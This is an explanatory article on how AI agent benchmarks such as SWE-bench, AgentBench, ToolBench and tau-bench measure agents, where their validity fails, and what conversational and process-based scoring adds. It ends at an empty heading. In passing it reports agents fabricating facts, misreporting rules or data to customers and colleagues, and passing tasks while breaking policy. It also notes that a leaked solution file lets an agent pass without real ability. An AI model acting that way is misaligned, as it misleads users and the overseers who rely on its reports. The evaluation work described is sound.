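# The limits of standard AI agent benchmarks, and how their quality is checked

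## What do AgentBench, ToolBench, SWE-bench and HELM measure?

A benchmark for AI systems is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring attempts at them. Every system faces the same tasks, so their scores can be compared. Benchmarks for language models, which are programs that take in and produce text, have mostly consisted of questions with known answers. In 2023 several research groups published benchmarks for AI agents. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in several steps, using tools and seeing their results. For example, it might run a command on a computer and use the output to choose its next command.

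HELM, from 2022, belongs to the older type. AgentBench, ToolBench and SWE-bench, all from 2023, test whether a model can complete a task in a piece of software. Researchers and practitioners use scores on such tests to track progress and inform decisions, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Zhu and colleagues collected 17 agent benchmarks that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek use, or that won awards at academic conferences.

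### One task, from instruction to score

SWE-bench consists of bug reports and feature requests from real software projects. One task concerns Sphinx, a program that generates documentation for code. Someone had reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that a Sphinx extension formatted the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. The model receives this report, called an "issue" on GitHub, as its instruction and has to change the code to fix the problem.

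The environment is the software world in which the agent acts. Here it is the Sphinx repository, the project's whole collection of code files, as it was before the human developers fixed the bug. A language model cannot open a file by itself, so it needs a scaffold, which some writers call a harness. This is the program that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and limits. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes a scaffold named SWE-Agent, which gives the model a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editor that checks the code for errors, and a tool for searching a directory. An agent working on the Sphinx bug would search for the faulty function, read it, edit it and submit a patch, which is a file listing the lines to change. The agent's trajectory is the full record of its messages, tool calls and tool results on one attempt.

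A grader then decides whether the agent did the task. In SWE-bench, the grader is a set of the project's own unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already passed and must still pass, which guards against a fix that breaks something else. The agent can read the older tests in the repository, but it cannot see the tests that the human developers added or changed along with their fix. An attempt succeeds only if the patch can be applied to the code and every test passes.

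Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe a failed attempt at this task in *SWE-bench*. Their model SWE-Llama, which they had trained on similar issues from other projects, edited the right function but rewrote it as though the setting were always on. The attempt failed a test that builds the documentation with the setting off. It scored zero, the same as if the model had edited the wrong file.

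SWE-Llama had no tools in that attempt. It received the issue and the relevant code in one long prompt and replied with one patch. The same model can get a different score with a scaffold, and the choice of scaffold matters a good deal, so an agent's score describes the model and scaffold together. On a hand-checked subset of SWE-bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 23% of the tasks with the SWE-Agent scaffold and 33.2% with Agentless, according to Brand and Denain.

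### The benchmarks as first published

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, which a group at Stanford University built to compare language models under the same conditions. Until then, developers had each picked their own tests, and the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios. The Stanford group tested 30 models from 12 organisations and raised that figure to 96%.

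HELM has 16 core scenarios, including question answering, summarising news and detecting toxic comments, and 26 narrower ones. A typical item is a multiple-choice question from an anatomy exam about which term describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state. The model receives five worked examples, then the question with four options, and may produce only one token, the letter of its answer. The seven measures are accuracy, calibration (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness (to typing errors, for example), fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The best model of the time, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, won more than 90% of head-to-head comparisons on accuracy.

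Nothing in HELM requires the model to act, and Liang and colleagues list planning among the abilities they did not explicitly study. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) cites HELM among the broad test suites that still miss the ability to act as an agent, and tries to fill that gap. Its team, from Tsinghua University, Ohio State University and UC Berkeley, assembled eight text-only environments, some new and some adapted from earlier work, with 1,091 problems in the test set, and tested 27 models on them.

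In each environment the model receives an instruction and then alternates with the software. It writes a short thought and an action, the environment returns the result, and so on until the model finishes or runs out of turns. The team's estimates of a typical length run from 5 turns for a database question to 35 for a household chore. What counts as success varies as well:

| Environment | What the agent does | Measure | GPT-4 | Average of 27 models |
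|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Runs commands in a terminal | Success rate | 42.4 | 10.8 |
| Database | Queries and edits tables | Success rate | 32.0 | 13.0 |
| Knowledge graph | Answers questions from a huge store of facts | F1 (overlap with the right answers) | 58.8 | 13.9 |
| Card game | Plays against a simple program | Reward | 74.5 | 12.0 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | Works out a hidden story from yes-or-no questions | Share of the story found | 16.6 | 3.5 |
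| Household | Moves objects about a simulated home | Success rate | 78.0 | 13.0 |
| Web shopping | Finds a product in a simulated shop | Reward | 61.1 | 30.7 |
| Web browsing | Clicks, selects and types on web pages | Success rate per step | 29.0 | 11.6 |

A plain average over the eight environments would give too much weight to those where scores tend to be high, such as web shopping. Liu and colleagues therefore divide a model's score in each environment by the average score of all 27 models there, then take the mean of the eight ratios. GPT-4 came first with 4.01, which means its scores were on average about four times those of the average model. The ratio was six in the household environment and about two in web shopping. The overall score compares GPT-4 with a set of models from 2023, many of them small and weak, and doesn't show what share of the work GPT-4 could do. The outcomes of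 individual runs are more informative. Across all models, 82.5% of the puzzle runs ended because the model reached the turn limit or began repeating itself, and 64.1% of the household runs ended because it chose an action that the environment did not allow.

ToolBench covers a narrower skill, the use of web APIs. An API is an interface through which one program requests data or a service from another, such as a weather forecast. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) gathered 16,464 APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, after discarding more than two thirds of those they first collected, many of which were broken or slow, or returned useless results. The team, mostly at Tsinghua University, built ToolBench primarily as training data, with 126,486 pairs of instructions and worked solutions. *ToolGate* (2026) still describes it as a widely adopted benchmark and data source. (A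 different ToolBench, a suite of eight tasks, comes from *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* (2023).)

ChatGPT wrote the instructions in ToolBench. The researchers showed it the documentation of a few APIs and asked for requests that would need them. In one of their sample requests, a user wants to name a kitten after Kobe and throw it a party, so they need cat facts, basketball news and a hotel in Houston. The researchers also told ChatGPT to include in each request every detail the APIs require, so the agent should never have to ask for a missing address or date.

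During a ToolBench test, the agent calls APIs, reads their real responses, and ends by either giving a final answer or giving up. In most of the published runs, it did not have to search the whole API collection, because the researchers gave it the small set of APIs that ChatGPT had used to write the instruction. Web services change daily and a task can have many good solutions, so Qin and colleagues could not fix one correct solution per task. Their grader, ToolEval, is ChatGPT with a list of written rules. It judges each attempt at least four times, and the majority verdict counts. The pass rate is the share of attempts it accepts. The win rate is the share of attempts it prefers to a baseline attempt at the same task, based on criteria such as the answer's richness and accuracy.

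GPT-4 had the best pass rate, 71.1%, using a search method that let it abandon an approach and go back. When it could not go back, it passed 57.2%, so here too the program around the model affected the score. ToolEval also records a pass if an agent tries all its APIs, gets nothing useful back and gives up. That is a reasonable way to judge the agent's conduct, but it means that 71.1% is not the share of users who would have got what they wanted. ChatGPT's verdicts agreed with those of human annotators 87.1% of the time on passing and 80.3% on which attempt was better. The human experts themselves often disagreed about the better attempt.

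SWE-bench, by a group from Princeton University and the University of Chicago, needs no such judge. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and dropped any change that didn't turn at least one failing test into a passing one. That left 2,294 tasks. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the human fix changed about 33 lines.

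No model of 2023 could read that much code at once. The researchers used a standard search program to pick files that looked relevant to the issue, put them in the prompt, and had the model write one patch. Claude 2, from the AI company Anthropic, resolved the most issues, 1.96%. With room for 27,000 tokens of code, the search program missed every file that needed editing in almost half of the cases. But Claude 2 still resolved only 4.8% when the researchers supplied exactly the files that the human fix had changed, so finding the right files was only part of the difficulty. Jimenez and colleagues called this method the simplest baseline and left agents to later work. By June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved 70.2% of the hand-checked subset with a custom scaffold.

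### How often the user speaks

HELM is a single-turn test in which the model receives one prompt, gives one answer, and has no environment to act in. People sometimes describe older benchmarks in general as "single-turn", but the term fits the agent benchmarks badly, because an agent in AgentBench may take dozens of turns. Liu and colleagues call AgentBench multi-turn, counting the exchanges between the agent and the software. The "user" role in their transcripts contains the original instruction followed by the environment's output, and no person, real or simulated, comes back to add a detail or change their mind.

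A better name for this arrangement is a single-instruction test, because the agent takes many steps in an environment but receives only one message from the user, at the start. In a dynamic-interaction test, a user or some other party responds while the agent works, or the environment changes on its own. One example is tau-bench, where the agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) calls it the dominant benchmark for conversational agents.

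| Benchmark | Kind of test | What the model may do | Grader | Best result when published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | Single-response | Give one answer | Mostly automatic scoring, on up to seven measures | text-davinci-002, ahead in over 90% of accuracy comparisons |
| AgentBench | Single-instruction, with two exceptions | Act in one of eight environments | A separate measure for each environment | GPT-4, 4.01 overall |
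| ToolBench | Single-instruction | Call web APIs, then answer or give up | ChatGPT, following written rules | GPT-4, 71.1% pass rate |
| SWE-bench | Single-response as first run; single-instruction with an agent | Write a patch; with a scaffold, also search and edit the code | The project's unit tests, partly hidden | Claude 2, 1.96% |

In AgentBench, only the card game and the puzzles involve another party. The card game has an opponent who makes its own moves, and in the puzzles a host answers the agent's questions with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". Neither is much like a customer with a problem. The host, for example, knows the whole story from the start and has no goals of its own.

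HELM tests language models rather than agents, but it appears alongside the other benchmarks because every agent contains a language model. Yehudai and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus a harness, and argue that testing the model's basic abilities is essential to understanding what the agent can and cannot do. A suite like HELM tests those abilities under uniform conditions, without a harness that could confound comparisons between models. It also measures properties that a success rate leaves out, such as bias and calibration. However, a model's good results on HELM don't show that an agent built on it will complete its tasks.

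### What it takes for a score to be valid

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Suppose a company sells a test of "legal research" that consists of questions about the dates of famous court cases. Even if the questions are clear and the marking is correct, a model with a good memory can get full marks without being able to look anything up, so the test measures memory rather than legal research. Liang and colleagues raised this issue about their own suite, HELM. They noted that every dataset in it had been through some quality control, but that the field had no common standard for showing that a dataset reflects the ability it is meant to measure.

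Agent benchmarks can fail in more ways than multiple-choice tests, because each task needs a working environment and the result is harder to grade. Zhu and colleagues define two requirements. Task validity requires that an agent succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity requires that the grader report success if and only if the agent succeeded.

A task lacks validity when its set-up lets an incapable agent pass or makes a capable one fail. For example, if an agent must cancel a hotel booking that is missing from the database, even the best agent will fail. If the agent's working folder contains a file with the solution, an agent that understands nothing about bookings can copy it and pass. Capable agents can also fail ToolBench tasks because the benchmark is designed to use live services that other people run and can change or withdraw.

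Outcome validity fails when the set-up is sound but the grader gets the result wrong. For example, if an agent has to email a customer the March invoice and the grader checks only that an email went to the right address, an empty email passes. A grader can also reject a correct answer, such as "4.5" when it expects "4.50". In SWE-bench, outcome validity depends on how much the unit tests cover. The faulty Sphinx patch failed because one test happened to switch the setting off. Without that test, the patch would have counted as a fix if it passed the others.

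## What does a benchmark miss when the user speaks only once?

In a single-instruction test, the opening message has to contain everything the agent needs, because there is nobody to ask later. Benchmark makers take care over this. ToolBench's requests are complete by design, and the people who hand-checked SWE-bench removed issues that were too vague. This makes the grading fairer, but it also means that some abilities never come into play. Suppose someone asks an agent to remove the duplicates from a list of customers. The agent may need to:

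- notice that information is missing, since the request doesn't say which of two conflicting records to keep
- ask for it, with a question that the user can answer
- take a correction, such as "No, keep the older address"
- keep to earlier constraints as the conversation grows, such as an instruction from ten messages ago to leave archived customers alone

Exchanges like these are common when developers work with coding agents. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) cites a study of recorded sessions in which users corrected or rejected the agent's output 44% of the time, while the agents asked for clarification only 1–2% of the time.

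### One bug, described fully and briefly

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies missing information by shortening real bug reports from SWE-bench. In one report, a method (a named piece of code) called Header.fromstring fails when it receives bytes (raw data) instead of text. The shortened report describes a method that fails on bytes although a similar one accepts both bytes and text, but it omits the faulty method's name. A developer who has just run into the bug could easily send such a message, forgetting that the agent hasn't been told which method they were using.

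The unit tests that grade the repair are the same in every case, but their verdict means different things:

| What the agent gets | If the tests pass | If the tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| The full report | It can repair a bug that someone has described precisely | It could not produce a working repair |
| The short report, with nobody to ask | It found the method by searching, guessed well, or remembered the fix from its training data | It may have repaired the wrong method, or failed at the repair |
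| The short report and a user who answers questions | It got the information it needed and made the repair | Its trajectory shows whether it failed to ask, asked a poor question or could not use the answer |

A short bug report is a poor test by itself when the agent has nobody to ask. If two methods have the same flaw and the agent fixes the one the benchmark doesn't check, it has done what the report requested but still scores zero, so the task lacks validity. Vague requests fairly test whether an agent notices gaps only when it can do something about them.

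### When the instruction arrives in pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each one into small pieces. One was a math problem about how long a boy needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for a snowball fight, then gives his speed, the target and the melting rate in separate messages. A user simulator, a language model that plays the user, chose the next piece and worded it to fit the conversation.

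The six types of task included writing Python functions, database queries and API calls. The models only wrote answers and had no environment to act in, so this tested language models rather than agents. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each format, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

Scores in the conversations were on average 39% lower than with the complete instruction. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote correct database queries 93% of the time when it had the whole request and 46% when it got the request piece by piece. Splitting the request did little harm by itself, since models kept 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces as a list in one message. The conversations were lenient in that a model could offer an answer after every message and needed only one to be correct.

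A lower average can mean that a model has lost the ability to do a task, or that it now succeeds in some runs and fails in others. To separate the two, Laban and Hayashi compared the ten scores for each instruction, which range from 0 to 100. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of those scores, and unreliability as the 90th percentile minus the 10th. A model whose 90th percentile is 95 and whose 10th is 35 has an aptitude of 95 and an unreliability of 60. In the split conversations, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, leaving good and bad runs of the same instruction about 50 points apart.

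So the models could usually still solve the task, but in many conversations they went wrong and did not recover. They tended to propose a full answer too early, guessing the missing details, and then stick to it. Laban and Hayashi also tried ending the conversation with a message that listed all the earlier information again. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received the same list with no conversation before it. It had all the information both times, so the earlier exchange must have lowered its score.

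People rarely give only one fact per message, and Laban and Hayashi accept that testing models this way can seem adversarial. But in a smaller trial with 31 instructions and two models, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to cause the problem. The researchers also didn't tell the models that more information was coming, so the results reflect how models behave by default.

Newer models still show the drop. When Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss was 33%, down from 39% for earlier models, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10–20%.

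The drop doesn't seem to be a fixed limit, though. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a training method that recovered 75–100% of the loss in the models trained with it. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the problem to a gap between what users express and what models understand. It reports a smaller loss when a second model rewrote the user's messages as explicit instructions. If developers fix the problem this way, scores on complete instructions won't show the improvement.

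### When the agent can ask

Vijayvargiya and colleagues took all 500 tasks in the hand-checked subset of SWE-bench and had GPT-4o shorten each issue until an agent should no longer be able to solve it. They then tested six models with the full issue, with the short version alone, and with the short version plus a simulated user who had read the full issue and knew which files needed changing. In the last condition, the prompt required the agent to ask questions.

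Asking raised the success rate by up to 74% over the short version alone, but it did not make up for everything the short version left out. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

The researchers then let the agents decide whether to ask questions. Each task came with either the full or the short issue, and ideally the agent would ask only about the short ones. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 made the right choice 74% of the time, but it failed to ask about 44% of the short issues. A prompt that stressed the importance of asking raised its accuracy to 89%. With the same prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly everything, including 93% of the full issues.

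Qwen 3 Coder never asked the user a question, whichever prompt it received. It does about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 on ordinary SWE-bench tasks, so the usual score doesn't show the large difference between the two models.

The agents that did ask questions varied in skill. The Claude Sonnet models usually searched the code first, then asked about things only the user could know, such as the exact behaviour that was wrong. Deepseek-v2 often asked about code details that a person reporting a bug would not know. Llama's questions were too general to draw out much information.

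The gain from asking would probably be smaller than 74% in everyday work. The short issues were vaguer than most vague issues people write, which tend to include some code or an error message. The simulated user was also always willing to help.

More recent models differ just as widely in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports results from 100 sessions per model on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

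An agent's performance in conversation also depends heavily on its scaffold. King and Flanigan turned the same 500 SWE-bench tasks into conversations that open with a brief request. With a standard scaffold, GPT-5 solved 47.5% and the smaller GPT-5-mini 34.3%. With a scaffold designed to make the agent ask about unclear points, they solved 54.6% and 54.2%. GPT-5's lead shrank from 13.2 points to 0.4, even though the tasks and tests were the same.

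A wrong guess can do more damage when an agent runs commands on live systems than when it fixes a bug, where it can usually just try again. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) covers 69 families of live-system tasks, modelled on real incidents, with instructions that vary in how much they leave open. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction was ambiguous about the target. Signs that a mistake would have wide effects did little to make them more careful.

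### Requests as developers type them

*Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2025) makes SWE-bench more realistic in a different way, by rewriting its issues in the style of the messages that developers send to coding assistants. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rewriting changed several features of each request at once, which makes it hard to tell which ones affected the agents.

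Kim and colleagues aimed to vary the features separately. They first examined the opening requests from 718 real sessions. In 88% of them, the user only stated the problem, sometimes with a link or other minor context. The same was true of 7% of the issues in two versions of SWE-bench. Issues there often also include steps to reproduce the bug, details of the user's system and a description of the correct behaviour. The researchers then shortened and reworded 381 issues to match the real requests.

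All seven models tested did worse on the shorter requests, by 6.4 percentage points on average. The best of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. Casual wording had no consistent effect, so the loss came from the missing content. For bugs, leaving out what the program should do instead lowered scores by 8 points on average, while leaving out the steps to reproduce the bug and the details of the user's system made no measurable difference.

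The agents in this study could not ask for clarification. Some of the loss may be unfair to them, because the hidden tests can check for behaviour that was not in the short request. Kim and colleagues also chose issues that contained every type of information, so they had more to remove than they would from a typical issue. Still, a loss of 6.4 points is modest given how much they removed, which suggests that agents can work out a good deal from the code. The researchers did not test the strongest coding models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.

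### When the user corrects and adds

Developers often give a vague instruction, look at the result, and then explain what they wanted. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in this kind of exchange, using two versions of 75 complex tasks from three coding benchmarks. In one version, the agent received all the requirements at the start. In the other, a user simulator opened with a brief request, inspected the code as it developed, and corrected the agent or added requirements until it had conveyed them all. The researchers modelled the simulator on a type of user they often found in recorded sessions, an experienced developer who writes short, critical messages. Both versions used the same graders.

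| Model | Solved, all requirements at the start | Solved, in conversation | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | $5.09, then $11.80 |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | $2.78, then $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | $2.55, then $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | Not given |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | $2.96, then $6.10 |

The two best models solved about half as many tasks in conversation. To find out why, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT 5.5 label the causes of failure in 287 unsuccessful attempts. About a third of the labels were for plain coding mistakes. Another third were for requirements the user had mentioned earlier but the agent never carried out. By the end, the stronger models' code addressed more than 90% of the user's goals on average, so they had mostly found out what the user wanted and then got some part of it wrong. About 12% of the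 labels were for requirements the simulator never passed on. The agents can't be blamed for those, and without them the drop would be somewhat smaller.

### The case for a single instruction

A fixed instruction makes agents easier to compare because they all read the same words. In a conversation, what an agent learns depends on what it asks and on which model simulates the user. When Raghavendra and colleagues used Opus 4.7 as the simulator, GPT 5.5 solved 25.3% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 22.7%. With GPT 5.5 as the simulator, Opus 4.8 solved 30.7% and GPT 5.5 solved 24.0%. Differences of this size could be chance in a test of 75 tasks, but a fixed instruction removes the simulator as a possible cause. It also avoids the question of whether a simulated user behaves like a real one. The conversations also cost between two and three and a half times as much as the fixed instructions.

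Some real work does arrive in one message, and for that work the user needs an agent that can carry on without help. A developer may hand over a carefully written issue in the evening and check the result the next morning. An agent that sorts incoming invoices overnight has nobody to consult.

In *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) accept that some tasks suit full automation, but argue that many others can't be fully specified at the start because people find out what they want as the work proceeds. In one of their examples, a data scientist asks an agent to analyze a survey about coffee. The agent delivers a finished report with hundreds of lines of code, and the data scientist misses the wrong assumptions in it.

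They propose scoring the person and the agent together over the whole exchange. Their measures include the best result the pair reaches, the improvement after the first draft, and the loss if the user gives up after several rounds without progress. They tested these measures on travel planning with a simulated user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's plans scored 0.57 out of 1 when it worked alone and 0.44 at the end of a conversation. When the scaffold added a step for deciding whether to involve the user, the final score was 0.64. The test covered one type of task and used models from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. But the results show that adding a user can make the outcome worse, which a test without a user would miss.

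It is less clear whether more user involvement is better, and I think it depends on the task. Shen and colleagues want agents to encourage longer exchanges when a task needs them. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark of 109 tasks rebuilt from recorded coding sessions, treats fewer user interventions as a sign of a better experience, and finds that stronger agents generally need fewer.

Measures of how well a user and an agent work together matter most for teaching, analysis and planning. A student or an analyst needs to understand the result, and taking part in the work helps them do so. These measures matter less for a bug with a clear fix, because the person who reports a crash wants it fixed with as little effort as possible.

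If a benchmark's tasks and graders are sound, a single-instruction score indicates what share of similar tasks the agent can complete with the same scaffold, given a complete description and no help. That is useful to anyone who has written specifications to hand over. The score doesn't measure how often the agent will satisfy someone who types a two-line request, or whether it will ask before acting on a guess.

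Model rankings partly carry over from complete instructions to shortened requests and conversations. When Kim and colleagues shortened the requests, the best model and the two weakest kept their places, but three of the four in between, which had been within two points of each other, changed order. In the conversations that Raghavendra and colleagues ran, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 stayed ahead of the rest, while Sonnet 4.6 rose from last place to third. A twenty-point lead on complete instructions is likely to persist in conversation, though it may shrink, while a lead of two points may disappear.

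## What is lost when only the final result is scored?

Most graders check only what an agent leaves behind, such as a patched file or an updated database. Suppose a customer is owed a $40 refund, and the shop's rules require an agent to confirm a customer's identity before paying anything out. One agent asks for the order number and email address, checks them, and issues the refund. Another issues it without checking anything. The shop's database ends up the same, so a grader that compares it with the correct final state gives both agents a 1, even though the second agent would also have paid an impostor.

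Scoring only the final result can also make different failures look the same. Suppose a monthly sales report takes ten steps, from downloading the data to emailing the finished file. One agent can't download the data and stops at step 1. Another completes eight steps but fails at step 9, converting the file to the right format. Both score 0, although the second agent may need only a small fix.

Process measures score how an agent worked and can distinguish between attempts with the same final result. They require a record of the agent's trajectory, and someone has to decide which parts of it matter.

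### Partial credit for unfinished tasks

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced a measure called the progress rate in *AgentBoard*, a benchmark of 1,013 problems of nine kinds, including household chores, text games, web shopping and spreadsheets. They split many of the goals into subgoals by hand. For "put a clean egg in the microwave", the agent has to open the fridge, take out an egg, clean it in the sink, and put it in the microwave. Once it has opened the fridge, its progress is 0.25.

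For a task with K subgoals, the progress after step t is:

r(t) = the highest value of [f(i, 1) + f(i, 2) + … + f(i, K)] / K over all steps i up to t

Here f(i, k) is 1 if the situation after step i matches subgoal k, and 0 otherwise. Because the formula takes the highest value so far, an agent keeps its credit even if it later undoes its work. If each step of the sales report is a subgoal, the two agents score 0 and 0.8. Other tasks have a target state, such as a completed spreadsheet, and their progress rate is the highest similarity to the target so far, from 0 to 1.

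Partial credit is most useful when nearly every attempt fails. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b completed 2.1% and 3.9% of the tasks, which hardly separates them, but their average progress differed more, at 18.9% and 24.6%. Partial credit can also help locate a fault. On tasks that involved tools, CodeLlama-34b made more progress than the smaller CodeLlama-13b but completed fewer tasks, because it often failed to issue the final "finish" command.

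In web shopping, however, the progress rate separated models less well than the success rate did. GPT-4 completed 39.0% of the shopping tasks and Lemur-70b 11.6%, but their progress rates were 76.5% and 71.8%.

To check the measure, Ma and colleagues compared it with human ratings of 60 trajectories for each of eight task types. The correlation was above 0.95 for every task type. The raters were four of the paper's authors, though they did not see the automatic scores.

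### Required and forbidden events

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, score an agent by events that must or must not happen along the way. The benchmark, from Apple, simulates a phone assistant with 34 tools and has 1,032 scenarios, with GPT-4o playing the user. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message but the phone's mobile service is off. There are four required events, or "milestones":

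1. The phone's mobile service is switched on.
2. The agent looks up the right contact, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the right details, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The phone's records contain a message to exactly the right number, with roughly the expected text.

Between milestones, the agent can take other steps, such as trying to send the message, getting an error and trying again. A program scores how well each turn of the trajectory matches each milestone, from 0 to 1. It then finds the best set of matches in a permitted order and averages their scores. An agent that switches on the service and finds the contact, but then runs out of turns, reaches two of the four milestones and scores 0.5.

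Forbidden events, or "minefields", mostly appear in scenarios where the agent lacks a tool it needs. In one of these, it has to calculate a length of time but cannot find out the current time. It should say that it can't do the task. GPT-4 made up the current time and did the calculation anyway. The full score is:

score = average milestone match × (1 if no forbidden event occurred, otherwise 0)

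A single forbidden event therefore cancels all credit. This rule can favour agents that do very little. GPT-4o was the best model overall, scoring 73.0 to the small model Mistral-7B's 29.8, but in the scenarios with a missing tool GPT-4o scored 42.0 and Mistral scored 76.8. Mistral often failed to call any tool at all, so it rarely called a forbidden one. Lu and colleagues describe this as a side effect, not a strength.

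This method would suit the refund rule from the opening example, with an identity check as a milestone that must come before the payment. However, ToolSandbox does not cover authentication or mandatory confirmation.

### Success only when the agent keeps the rules

A stricter method counts a success only if the agent also followed every rule that applied. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) does this for web tasks and calls the result "completion under policy". The agents completed up to 34% of the tasks, but fewer than two-thirds of those successes followed all the rules. Of the violations, 70% concerned user consent or strict execution of the task. When a task had more than five active rules, completion under policy fell from 18.2% to 7.1%. All three agents ran on GPT-4o, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

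An all-or-nothing rule treats a trivial slip like a disastrous one. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, instead measure how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm this does. A judging model looks for violations, and the worst one in each task gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. Then:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity in those tasks)

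Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10 of 100 tasks, eight times with low severity and twice with high. The average severity is 0.4, so its safety score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96. That score looks excellent even though the agent caused two serious incidents. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare but catastrophic failures.

### The cost of a success

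Two agents that complete the same tasks may use very different amounts of money and time. A simple measure is cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. Steps per success is calculated the same way.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) recorded the cost of running nine models on nine agent benchmarks. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000 in total. On a web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The most expensive model they ran was among the models with the best accuracy for a given budget on only one of the nine benchmarks.

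Costs in dollars go out of date quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release. Counting tokens avoids this problem but can change which models look most efficient. Claude Opus 4.1 was among the most efficient models on three of eight benchmarks when measured by tokens, but on only one when measured by price.

Using fewer steps isn't always better, because checking one's work takes extra steps. On three benchmarks, agents that used tools to check their results were 13–87% more likely to succeed than those that didn't. This is a correlation, and easier tasks may also be easier to check, but a measure that rewards only short trajectories could discourage useful checking.

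### Successes that conceal violations

How often do agents reach the right result in the wrong way? Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, studied this on tau-bench's shop and airline tasks. The researchers, from the travel technology company Amadeus, tested three models and ran each task four times. GPT-5 then judged the trajectories, including its own, on six points:

- whether the agent's actions followed the company's rules
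- whether it described those rules correctly
- whether it had done what it said it had done
- whether it reported data from its tools correctly
- whether it respected the user's stated wishes
- whether it answered the user's direct questions

The researchers score each of the six points as 1 or 0, then multiply them all by the original score, which is also 1 or 0. An attempt keeps its 1 only if the agent passes every point. If an attempt originally scored 1 but the agent failed at least one point, the researchers call it a "corrupt success".

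| Model | Domain | Original success rate | Success rate with all six points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the shop tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi under the original scoring but lower under the stricter scoring. The share of these tasks that GPT-5 completed in all four attempts fell from 58% to 24%.

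Some of the corrupt successes would have caused trouble. In one conversation, Kimi changed a customer's booking correctly but told them a flight leaving at 11 pm would leave at 5 pm. In another, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member of the airline's loyalty scheme. GPT-5 looked up the account, which showed a regular membership, then passed the customer to a human colleague with a note calling them a Gold member. It scored 1 because it had looked up the account and left the database unchanged. The colleague could easily have paid compensation the customer wasn't owed.

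Other violations were minor. Kimi, for example, lost credit because it said that the cheapest tickets can't be modified but didn't mention that the customer could still upgrade the cabin. We therefore can't tell from the 27–78% range how many successes were harmful. None of the models exposed personal data or mixed up customers' accounts.

### What the logs contain

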